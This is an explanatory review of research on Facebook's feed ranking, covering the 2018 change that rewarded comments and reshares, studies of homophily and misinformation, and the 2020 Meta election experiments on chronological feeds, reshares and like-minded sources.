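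Much of the staff's concern was about reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," researchers wrote in internal memos. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting deep reshares, arguing that they could make harmful posts go viral before Facebook could catch them.

Facebook staff later focused on a part of the ranking they called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). It raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or reshare it further down a chain of reshares. The company had not meant to reward likes on a newspaper's post, because those were not interactions with a friend. But a newspaper or politician could still earn points by publishing something users would reshare for their friends to argue about, according to a staff document quoted in *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez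 and Sobbrio, 2026).

A second invented example shows how strong this boost could be. A woman has little interest in a link about a local crime, and her own likely reactions are worth 0.2 points. There is a 5% chance that she will reshare it, and if she does, her friends' comments and reshares will be worth an expected 60 points. If the ranking counts those points in full, the link gains 0.05 × 60 = 3 points from her friends' possible reactions and ranks above a photo from her cousin that she is much more likely to enjoy.

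### The partial fix and Facebook's reply

In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects and countries. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

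The tests are better evidence than the complaints, because Facebook could compare feeds with and without the boost. The tests suggest that at least some false content spread because of a specific ranking choice, and that Facebook could reduce it without removing friends or reshares from the feed. But Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much false content fell.

Facebook disputed the wider conclusion. Its spokesman Andy Stone replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told CNN that the change was not a "sea change" because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* includes a longer statement in which the company said that meaningful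 engagement with friends and family was better for wellbeing than the alternative.

Stone's point about long-run trends is sound, but the staff had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded anger and falsehood. The statement about wellbeing is harder to accept because it refers to research on talking to friends, while the new ranking mostly counted comments and reshares, whatever their tone. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen. The surveys did not ask about mood, and neither the company's statements nor the leaked memos, as the reporters describe them, include a measurement of users' wellbeing before and after the change.

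The effect on time spent is also unclear. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. The two groups of staff may have measured different things or periods. Time spent is in any case a weak guide to compulsive use.

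By September 2018 Facebook had moved 11 countries from the new ranking to a mixture of meaningful interactions and more video, after finding that the new ranking was reducing its daily Android users in India. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that promoting public content was a better way to get people to open the app.

### Sharing news among like-minded people

Outside researchers have looked for the effects of the change in a dataset that Meta gave academics. It covers web links shared on Facebook at least 100 times and counts how often users saw, clicked and shared each one every month. For American users, it divides the counts among five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative.

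Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, used these data to argue that Facebook's emphasis on close connections was itself the problem. Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics, reasoned that friends tend to share each other's politics, so a feed that favours friends should carry news mostly between people who agree. To measure this, he estimated how much a share by one political group increased the number of times each group saw the article in the following month:

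views(j, next month) = β × views(j, this month) + [θ + χ × closeness(i, j)] × shares(i, this month) + error

Here i is the group that shares the article and j is the group that may see it. Closeness is highest when the two groups are the same and falls with each step of political distance. Including this month's views helps to separate the effect of the share from the article's existing appeal. The term χ is Shaw's measure of homophily. If a share by very liberal users produces 10 extra views among very liberal users, 8 among the next group, 6 among moderates and so on, then χ is 2.

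Homophily jumped at the start of 2018 and stayed higher. Shaw's regression on the logarithm of homophily gave a coefficient of 1.17, which implies that homophily rose to about 3.2 times its earlier level, an increase of roughly 220%. Shaw reports the rise as 117%, but reading the coefficient directly as a percentage is accurate only for small changes.

The size of the jump may be a poor measure of echo chambers, however. Suppose Facebook doubled the views of every share, so that the views in the example became 20, 16, 12 and so on. The political mix of the audience would stay the same, but χ would double from 2 to 4. Some of the increase may have come from wider reach, since the new ranking gave extra points to reshares.

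Shaw then examined the 35 news outlets that American users engaged with most, using about 811,000 articles from January 2017 to January 2019. He scored the outlets' reliability with a 2017 survey of the public. After the change, shares rose by roughly a fifth for outlets scoring below about 0.48 out of 1 and fell by about as much for outlets scoring above that. Visits to the outlets' own websites and Google searches for them did not shift in the same way, which suggests that the cause was on Facebook.

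The "unreliable" group below the line includes Infowars and Breitbart, but also CNN, Fox News, NBC and CBS, while USA Today and the New York Times fall just above the line. Shaw's result is therefore stronger evidence of Facebook favouring outlets with a lower public reputation than of it favouring false news. The 35 outlets also accounted for only about 12% of news shares on Facebook in early 2018. More sharing did not always mean more readers. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures showing that BuzzFeed and Breitbart, which have two of the lowest scores, lost 13% and 46% of their traffic in the first half of 2018.

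Users also became more partisan in what they shared. Shaw measured how much more likely people who had seen news from an outlet were to share it if its politics matched their own. This preference, which he calls tribalism, rose sharply. He also had a language model rate some headlines for divisiveness and trained a second model to rate the rest. He found that divisive articles gained shares, especially those from the less reliable outlets. Shaw advises more caution about this result because the second model makes errors, particularly with the most and least divisive headlines.

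He combined the results by estimating how much each outcome changed for every 1% increase in homophily.

| Outcome | Nine months either side of the change | Three months either side |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for sharing news from one's own side | +0.44% | +0.52% |
| Lead of unreliable outlets over reliable ones | +0.39% | +0.34% |
| Average divisiveness of shared articles | +0.05% | +0.04%, not significant |

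To explain these results, Shaw extends a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which people care about their reputations. A person who sees an article can share it, ignore it or object to it. Sharing has this payoff:

payoff = (u if the article is true, or −c if it is false) + κ × reshares − d × objections

Here u is the reward for sharing something true, c is the penalty for sharing something false, and κ and d set how much the person cares about other people's reactions. Suppose κ and d are both 1, and an article reaches ten people. Each person who agrees with it has a 20% chance of resharing it, and each person who disagrees has a 20% chance of objecting. With six supporters and four opponents, the expected social reward is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the feed shows the article to nine supporters and one opponent, the reward rises to 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so sharing becomes safer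 and more rewarding even though the sharer's opinions are the same.

Shaw calls this an "agitation bubble", in which people expect only their own side to see what they share. In a filter bubble, people see only their own side's news. His data give this distinction some support, because the news in people's feeds did not become more one-sided at the time of the change. He thinks this was because Facebook also cut back posts that came directly from publishers, whom users had often chosen for their politics. But the data don't cover who objected to an article or what sharers expected, so the reputational mechanism is plausible but was not directly observed here.

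Homophily also hurts good journalism in the model. People become less afraid of being corrected, which helps doubtful articles, but articles also stop spreading beyond small groups, which hurts reliable ones more. This fits Shaw's finding that nearly all outlets got more shares per view after the change, while the reliable outlets lost views.

### Extreme users and heavy weights on comments

Germano and colleagues explain the same change without relying mainly on friendship. In their model, each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or reshare after the click adds a further η, the extra weight the platform gives to such reactions. People with extreme views are more likely to react. Suppose a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, but 5 readers reshare the moderate one and 20 reshare the extreme one. The two tie if η is 0, but if η is 10, the extreme article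 leads by 300 to 150 and moves up the feed, where moderates see it and click on it too.

In the model, giving reactions more weight moves the most accurate information up the ranking when people of all opinions are equally likely to react, as they may be with restaurant reviews. The same weight does harm on subjects where people with extreme views are the most active. Personalizing the ranking for each political camp further increases polarization in the model, but not misinformation.

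*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) covers American users of 1,231 popular news sites between 2017 and 2020. Very liberal and very conservative users were more likely than moderates to comment on, like or react angrily to news posts they saw. The difference was smallest for plain shares. This suggests that Facebook's heavy weight on comments may have mattered more than its weight on reshares, which its staff focused on most.

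In their four-year series, engagement with news fell until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020, then dropped suddenly. After the 2018 change, the political gap between the news sites that conservatives and liberals clicked on widened moderately, and the share of clicks going to low-quality sites rose after a brief fall. Both then declined gradually until early 2020, while the new ranking was still in place. In 2020, when Facebook had reportedly reduced the boost for reshares, engagement fell, but the gap and the low-quality share rose more sharply than in 2018.

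If rewarding reshares had been the main cause, reducing their weight in 2020 should have made things better. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that this change may have made comments relatively more important. But either the pandemic or the presidential election that year could also have sent people to partisan sites, and Fraxanet and colleagues do not claim that the ranking changes caused either shift.

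### Polarization in surveys

Germano and colleagues looked for changes in people's political views, rather than in the partisan news they shared. They used monthly and weekly polls of Italian adults from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after Facebook's change. The internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves on the left or right instead of near the centre; the average across the whole sample was 36%. This increase was about 0.1 SD and appeared from the third month after the change.

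Their affective polarization also rose. Germano and colleagues report an increase of 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 SD, although they describe the effect as about 0.9 SD, which would be enormous.

Even the smaller figure is surprisingly large. Leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020 reduced affective polarization in the US by 0.031 SD, which was not statistically significant. It would be odd for a change in ranking to have four times that effect, though a few months of exposure in Italy may differ from six weeks without Facebook in the US. The poll also did not ask about Facebook, and people who got their politics online saw other content too. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The results hold when the researchers exclude the months before the vote, but a campaign can keep affecting people after election day.

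American polls with a question on Facebook use give a similar result. Between 2016 and 2019, the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by about 4 to 7 points relative to users of other social media, depending on the method. The polls covered only six dates, three before the change and three after, so it is hard to check whether the two groups were already on different trends. In the strictest version of the analysis, Facebook users started out about 5 points less likely to describe themselves this way, so much of the increase only brought them level with the other users.

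### One date and several changes

Facebook changed the feed for everyone over a few months, so none of these studies can compare American users who got the new ranking with a group who kept the old one. Shaw's elasticities look more precise than this allows. Each is in effect the jump in an outcome in early 2018 divided by the simultaneous jump in homophily, based on 18 monthly observations. If anything else made people share more partisan news that spring, the calculation wrongly includes that increase in the effect of homophily.

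Several other things changed too. At the same time, a separate Facebook update demoted news outlets the public distrusted. It should have hurt unreliable outlets, so it is unlikely to explain their gains directly, though some could have picked up the audience of the fringe sites it demoted. Shaw found no sign of this in the first three months of 2018, when outlets outside his sample kept about 88% of news shares. The update may explain why Fraxanet and colleagues saw one cluster of low-quality sites suddenly lose clicks around the time of the change. American politics was also growing more intense before the midterm elections of November 2018.

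The more serious problem is that the update's point system also gave far more weight to comments and reshares, while Shaw's method requires that the update affected news sharing only by increasing homophily. The model by Germano and colleagues shows that the new weights could have produced partisan sharing and divisive headlines on their own. But the polls can't confirm their explanation either, because the update's discount for strangers also made feeds more friend-based, and the polls can't separate the two effects.

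The link data are totals for five large political groups and do not track individuals, so a rise in partisan sharing could come from many people changing slightly or from a small number of very active users. Shaw's study and the four-year series draw on the same data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate sources would be. The data also leave out photos, private messages and family news, which were the posts Zuckerberg said he wanted to promote.

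Neither explanation requires people's beliefs to have changed, and a later experiment that removed reshares from feeds found no detectable effect on beliefs. Facebook's tests of downstream MSI remain the best evidence from this episode on the spread of false content, because staff changed only one part of the ranking. A similar test could have settled the dispute over friendship by raising the closeness multipliers for some users and the comment weights for others. Facebook says it ran three tests before launch, each using a different strength of the whole scale. If the closeness multipliers and comment weights changed together in all three, even the full results would not show which of them made the feed angrier.

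## The chronological feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In the autumn of 2020, during the US presidential election, outside academics and Meta researchers randomly assigned Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranked one. Facebook's 2018 change had lacked such a controlled test. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change on either app. Both feeds drew mostly on accounts that users had chosen, so the experiment tested the order of posts rather than whether they came from friends or strangers.

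### Recruitment and design

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Science*, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where the lead author, Andrew Guess, teaches. Meta recruited them in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their feeds, as Prithvi Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They were adults living in the US who agreed to answer up to five surveys and share records of their activity on the app. The researchers also asked to track what they did elsewhere online.

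From 24 September to 23 December, the treated group saw the newest posts first and the control group kept the ranked feed. The researchers weighted participants by traits such as predicted politics, number of friends and days active, so that the results would describe users in general and not only volunteers.

Guess told Matt Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, why the team tested a chronological feed. It follows a simple rule that people understand, and Facebook and Twitter had both used it before they adopted engagement ranking. Campaigners also began proposing it as a policy while the team was preparing the study.

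Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published. But Meta paid for the research. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told Tech Policy Press in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that the company would not consider ideas that required new engineering. He judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced their independence.

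### A chronological feed that was not a friends' feed

The experiment changed the order of posts but left the pool of eligible posts mostly the same. On Facebook, that pool held posts from friends, groups the user had joined and Pages, the public accounts of publishers, businesses and celebrities. Instagram's ranked feed also relied far more on followed accounts than it does now. Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that the test took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in summer 2021, under pressure from TikTok, and calls the study "already historical".

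A chronological feed gives each source space in proportion to how often it posts. Suppose a woman's friends write 20 posts a day, while the groups and Pages she follows publish 180, including 9 from a Page that repeatedly posts false claims. On average, 10% of the posts she sees come from friends and 4.5% from that Page. If a ranked feed instead makes a friend's post three times as likely to appear as an ordinary group or Page post, and a post from the unreliable Page half as likely, friends supply about 25% of her feed and that Page about 2%.

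Removing the ranking can make a feed less friend-based. Guess's description of the Facebook results to Grossmann suggests that this happened, with posts from groups increasing relative to posts from friends.

Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that the result depends heavily on what the pool of posts contains. Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, says that Facebook's pool makes sense only with ranking, because a newest-first list brings in every group and Page with no penalty for people who post constantly. They expect that a feed of only friends' original posts, newest first, "would likely perform very differently". None of the project's three feed experiments tested this prediction. Besides the chronological feed test, one experiment removed reshares and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources.

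### Less time on the app

People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. The chronological feed thus cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. Some summaries, including Prithvi Iyer's, wrongly give the cut as 73%. People with the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less.

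Some of the time went to other apps. Prithvi Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (an extra 2.19 hours over the study) and 20% more on YouTube (an extra 5.63 hours). Over three months, that is about a minute and a half more a day on TikTok and just under four minutes more on YouTube. Michigan Public's *New study shows just how Facebook's algorithm shapes conservative and liberal bubbles* (2023) reports that people who lost the ranked feed on Facebook also went to Instagram.

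Because the experiment changed only one app, some people moved from a feed of connected accounts to apps that rely more on recommended posts from strangers. If a country required chronological feeds on every app, people would have fewer alternatives, so the effect on their total screen time could be larger.

Iyer and Schroeder read the drop in time spent as a sign that people liked the chronological feed less, though it could equally reflect less compulsive use. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether participants felt they had wasted less time, or which feed they would have picked afterwards, but the experiment's main outcomes were political.

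### More untrustworthy sources, fewer insults

The table shows how the mix of posts changed. The ranked columns give the average shares that the Annenberg School reports, and the chronological columns give those shares adjusted by the percentage changes it reports.

| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
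| Political posts | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2%, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, and uncivil content fell by 43%. The rise in content from untrustworthy sources amounts to fewer than two extra posts in every hundred.

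Guess and colleagues counted a post as untrustworthy if it came from an account with two or more reports against it, so the figure is only a proxy for how many false claims people saw.

The two changes probably point in opposite directions because Facebook's ranking both predicted engagement, which can favour posts that start arguments, and demoted material that Facebook had reason to distrust. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Guy Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, lists some of these demotions, including one for posts that Facebook's systems predicted to be false and that were awaiting a fact-check. He also says that from late 2019 the company phased out models that raised political posts it expected people to reshare. A newest-first feed removes both the demotions and the engagement predictions, so the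 experiment cannot show what would happen if a platform removed only one of them.

The chronological feed also changed whose posts people saw. On Facebook, the share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, a drop of about a tenth in each case. The shares from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences rose. Ranking thus seems to have favoured partisans on both sides over people in the middle, rather than showing users only their own side. Laura Edelson, who was not part of the project, told NPR that on politics "the algorithm is biased towards the extremes".

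Solomon Messing, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the paper's supplementary results. Messing, a former Facebook researcher who argued for this kind of collaboration before he left in January 2020, points out that the main figures cover everything people post, including holiday pictures. Among political posts alone, the ranked feed showed users less from like-minded sources and less political news from partisan outlets than the chronological feed did.

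Both readings fit the data. The ranked feed seems to have shown people more posts from friends who share their politics, but fewer political posts from those friends. Messing's figures matter more for polarization, since a conservative friend's non-political posts are unlikely to change anyone's view of Democrats.

### Facebook's emergency changes

For part of the experiment, the control group's feed differed from Facebook's ordinary one. The company had prepared "break the glass" measures in case of unrest after the vote. According to Rosen, these included limiting the spread of live videos that seemed to be about the election and automatically removing posts on weaker evidence of rule-breaking than usual.

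Several days after the election, Facebook also gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. Traffic rose for CNN, NPR and the *New York Times* and fell for partisan sites such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, according to the *New York Times* report republished as Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. The change began and ended during the experiment, since Facebook had withdrawn it by 16 December, the date that Gonzales (2020) gives for that report in *Facebook reverses US postelection algorithm that prioritized reputable news outlets*.

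Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these 63 temporary measures. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from false information, when the protection came partly from the measures. Bagchi and colleagues estimated their effect using Meta's dataset of widely shared links and outside ratings of more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was around 24% lower.

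If the measures cut content from untrustworthy sources in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, its share without them would have been about 3.4% (2.6 ÷ 0.76). The chronological feed's 4.4% would then be about 28% higher, instead of 69%. If the cut applied only to the roughly 51 of the experiment's 91 days that fell after the election, the ranked share would have been about 3.0% and the gap about 46%. On either rough estimate, the chronological feed still showed more content from untrustworthy sources, but by a much smaller margin.

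The 24% figure is uncertain because it compares two periods, with no group that kept the old ranking. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in false claims around the election might make the drop look larger than it was. They also defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues. The fall lasted almost three months after Facebook withdrew the boost for reputable publishers, so that boost cannot explain all of it. Some of the measures may also have affected both groups in the experiment, since posts that Facebook deletes disappear from chronological feeds too.

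In press coverage of the dispute, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and Meta and its partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The original paper included the caveat that a different ranking system might have given different results, but Bagchi and colleagues argue that this doesn't cover a control condition that changed during the study. *Science* published an editorial alongside their letter. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the paper didn't need a correction but that people citing it should know of the concerns, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

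*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, named for two academics from the project, criticizes the original papers for not mentioning the measures and for relying on Meta's own classifiers, which outsiders cannot check. Bagchi and colleagues got similar results from two independent sets of ratings, which gives some reassurance about the measurement of news sources, but nobody outside Meta can reproduce the figures for uncivil posts in the same way.

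The objection affects how to interpret the difference between the two groups, not whether the difference was real. The experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Facebook was deliberately making more cautious, so it is poor evidence about Facebook in a normal month. It is still good evidence that a platform can use ranking to reduce false information when it chooses to. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft report by congressional investigators, found that people considered the measures successful and that some company leaders hoped to keep them. When employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, Facebook told them it had always been temporary.

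### No detectable change in attitudes

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a chronological feed would reduce issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge and political participation. They found no significant change in polarization, in knowledge of the election or the news, or in whether people reported voting. The clear political effects were on the apps, where people with chronological feeds posted less about politics and were less likely to mention candidates or share that they had voted.

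Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, first presented the project's results as further evidence that social media has little "meaningful impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". In the published version of his post, he said only that there was little evidence that "key features of Meta's platforms alone" have such an impact. Even this narrower claim goes somewhat beyond what three months of data can support.

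Affective polarization in the US has a long-run growth rate of 0.021 SD a year, or about 0.005 SD in three months. With 23,000 people in two equal groups, the experiment's margin of error would be roughly ±0.026 SD before statistical adjustments, about five times as large. Even if ranking had caused all of that growth and the chronological feed had stopped it on the first day, the experiment would probably have missed the effect. Messing similarly argues that the data are too noisy to detect small effects that might build up over years. The result is still evidence against the idea that switching off ranking would quickly produce a large drop in polarization.

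The presidential campaign may also have masked any effect of one app, as it may have in the deactivation experiment. Iyer and Schroeder add that answers to surveys of settled attitudes rarely shift in response to short-term changes in a product. They cite a larger internal Facebook study in which big ranking changes did not affect answers to general questions about wellbeing. Facebook staff recommended asking people about specific experiences, such as whether they had recently seen something upsetting.

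The treated users' friends kept their ranked feeds. If ranking made a user's brother angrier and more likely to share attack ads, those ads would still appear in the user's chronological feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such spillovers make randomized trials badly suited to studying polarization across a society. Munger thinks the largest effects are on people who produce content, because they learn from audience reactions what to make next. Politicians and publishers had no reason to change their posts for the tiny fraction of users with chronological feeds, so the experiment could not detect such effects.

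The participants were also unusual. Even the control group used Facebook far more than the average user, and in the project's parallel experiment on reshares, only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation took part. Weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to let Meta and academics study them during an election. Light users might react differently to a chronological feed, as might the few very active partisans who supply much of the political content.

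## Friends, Pages and reshares on Facebook in the 2020 election

Apart from advertisements, a Facebook user's feed in 2020 held only posts from friends, Pages the user followed and Groups the user had joined. The academics and Meta researchers who ran the chronological feed experiment also traced how posts spread along these routes. Pages started most of the posts that spread widely, but ordinary users started most of those that fact-checkers rated false, which passed from person to person. In further experiments, the researchers reduced reshares, posts from politically like-minded sources and posts from untrustworthy sources. None of the experiments detectably changed people's political attitudes.

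### Three routes into the feed

Facebook caps friends at 5,000 per user but sets no limit on Page followers. CNN's Page has about 40 million. Groups have no fixed limit either, though Pantsuit Nation, one of the most popular in the US in 2020, had fewer than 3 million members. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) report the typical audience of each kind of account in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*.

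| Route | Mean audience | Median audience |
|---|---|---|
| User | 495 friends | 273 friends |
| Group | 4,153 members | 379 members |
| Page | 17,956 followers | 859 followers |

The means are far above the medians because a few accounts have enormous audiences.

The routes also differed in how much they separated liberals from conservatives. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) covers 208 million US users and about 640,000 political news articles. The researchers calculated the conservative share of each website's audience, then subtracted the average for the sites liberals saw from the average for the sites conservatives saw. Suppose there were only two sites, one with 80 conservative and 20 liberal readers and the other with the reverse. The average conservative would read a site whose audience was 68% conservative, and the average liberal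 one whose audience was 32% conservative, a gap of 36 points. The gap on Facebook was about 35 points.

News from Pages and Groups was much more segregated than news from friends. David Lazer, one of the researchers, explains in Northeastern University's *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that people may be friends despite disagreeing about politics. According to Iyer's summary of the study's conclusions, political agreement matters far more when people choose Pages and Groups.

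This complicates Shaw's argument that a feed favouring friends carries news mostly between people who agree. In 2020, political news from friends was less segregated than news from Pages or Groups. If Facebook had replaced friends' news links with links from Pages and Groups, people's political news would probably have become more segregated. The finding covers only links to political news, which made up 3.9% of what people saw. It also doesn't compare friends with recommended strangers, whose posts were not yet in the feed.

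Segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news their connections had made available, and higher still in the news they clicked on or shared. The first increase looks like an effect of ranking, but it almost disappears when the comparison uses individual articles instead of whole websites.

### Diffusion trees

González-Bailón and colleagues followed posts along these routes by drawing a diffusion tree for each post. The original post is the root, and each reshare adds a branch from the post someone saw to the copy they made. The size of a tree is its number of reshares. Its breadth is the largest number of reshares at any one distance from the root, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of reshares.

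Another measure, structural virality, is the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree:

v(T) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of posts in tree T, including the root, and d(i, j) is the number of steps between posts i and j. Suppose nine people reshare a Page's post. The score is 1.8 if all nine reshare it directly from the Page, and about 3.7 if they form a single chain, each resharing it from the person before. A higher score therefore indicates that a post spread more from person to person than by broadcast from one source.

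The researchers had data on all the roughly 1.02 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the start of February 2021. To protect privacy, Meta gave them details of individual reshare trees only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Those were 1.2% of the posts but drew 54.5% of the views. Researchers who had earlier studied Twitter had to guess who had passed a post to whom, and had no record of who merely saw it. Facebook's logs recorded both, but missed anyone who copied a post and pasted it as their own.

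### False posts and long chains

Pages started more than half of these large trees. Most trees extended fewer than five steps from the root, because a Page's followers reshared a post but their friends mostly did not. About 24% of the large trees that Pages started reached 100,000 views, compared with 8% of those that users started.

About 114,000 large reshare trees carried posts that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated false, or close copies of such posts. Users started 89% of them. One began with a phone video alleging that poll workers were handing out Sharpies to invalidate ballots, which collected 115,000 reshares. Compared with other posts that had the same number of reshares, false posts formed deeper trees, gained fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly. Earlier research on Twitter had found that false news spread faster than true news.

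On Facebook, 10.6% of false posts from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of false posts from users. But users posted so many more that, by a rough calculation from these percentages, they still accounted for at least two-thirds of the false posts that reached 100,000 views.

About 1% of users did most of the resharing of misinformation, and through them millions of others saw false posts. The researchers estimated the 1% figure from volunteers who had shared their activity records, because the trees did not identify individuals. The larger trees of false posts involved older and more conservative users. A post that reached someone several steps down a chain was a deep reshare, much like a forwarded video on WhatsApp.

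False claims may have spread through friends because of Facebook's enforcement rules, rather than because they naturally travel that way. Under the rules at the time, a Page that received two strikes from fact-checkers within 90 days, or a Group that received three, lost visibility for everything it posted afterwards. Ordinary users faced no comparable penalty, even if fact-checkers repeatedly rated their posts false. González-Bailón and colleagues think this difference is the simplest explanation, since people who want to spread a false claim would otherwise use the accounts with the biggest audiences.

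They could not test this, because the rule stayed the same throughout the study. Facebook extended the penalties to users in 2021, so researchers could check whether false posts stopped forming long chains after that. Fact-checkers also could not rate politicians' own claims on their Pages, so some false claims broadcast to large audiences were not counted. This makes misinformation appear to have spread more from person to person than it did.

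The timing also suggests that enforcement mattered. Daily views of large false trees fell from around 50 million in July 2020 to almost none just before the election, then jumped the day after. Large false trees multiplied in December as Facebook withdrew its emergency measures. The researchers had no control group and no full record of what Facebook did, but a collapse in political falsehoods in the last weeks of a presidential campaign is hard to explain without moderation.

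How researchers define misinformation also affects which route looks worst. Only about 16,000 of the 114,000 false trees came from a Page, Group or website that counted as untrustworthy, so counting by source misses about six in seven false trees, including nearly all those that users started. This matters for the chronological feed experiment and the experiments that follow, which all measured exposure by source.

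### Feeds without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed every reshare from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months around the election. These users saw less political news and clicked on less partisan news than a control group that kept its usual feed. They also saw nearly a third less content from untrustworthy sources, according to *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, a summary by the US think tank R Street. If such sources supplied 2.6% of the ordinary feed, as they did in the chronological feed experiment, the reduction was less than one post in a hundred.

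The feed also became less friend-based, as the share from friends fell by 10 percentage points while the share from Groups rose by 8 and from Pages by 2. Much of what friends contribute to a feed is reshared material, and when Facebook removed it, posts from Groups filled most of the space. The experiment therefore did not test a feed made up of friends' original posts.

Participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news, though it is uncertain whether this would hold for all users. They lost some accurate information along with the false, as people did when they left Facebook altogether. They spent only about 5% less time on the app and did not move to other platforms in significant numbers, so reshares seem to contribute little to time spent.

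The experiment found no significant change in polarization, people's judgments of whether factual claims were true, their trust in the media, their belief that the election was legitimate or their support for political violence. Facebook's own researchers had warned in internal memos about the content that reshares spread. The experiment supports their warnings about exposure to that content but not about its effect on beliefs.

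However, removing reshares from a few thousand feeds is very different from removing the reshare button for everyone, because the participants' friends could still reshare and posts kept spreading around them. If Facebook abolished resharing, a user's false post would rarely reach anyone beyond that user's own friends and followers, unless people copied it by hand. The effect on exposure could be much larger than a third, and it would be greatest for the user-written posts that the source-based measure leaves out.

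### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The other main worry about friend-based feeds is homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common it was among all adult US users. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, Pages and Groups that shared their politics, 14.7% from those on the other side, and the rest from sources in between. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side. About 7% of what the median user saw was political, so most posts from like-minded sources were about other things.

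The researchers then ranked all content from like-minded sources lower for half of 23,377 volunteers, again for three months. They demoted this content as much as they could without leaving some people with nearly empty feeds.

| Share of the feed | Control group | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |
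| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

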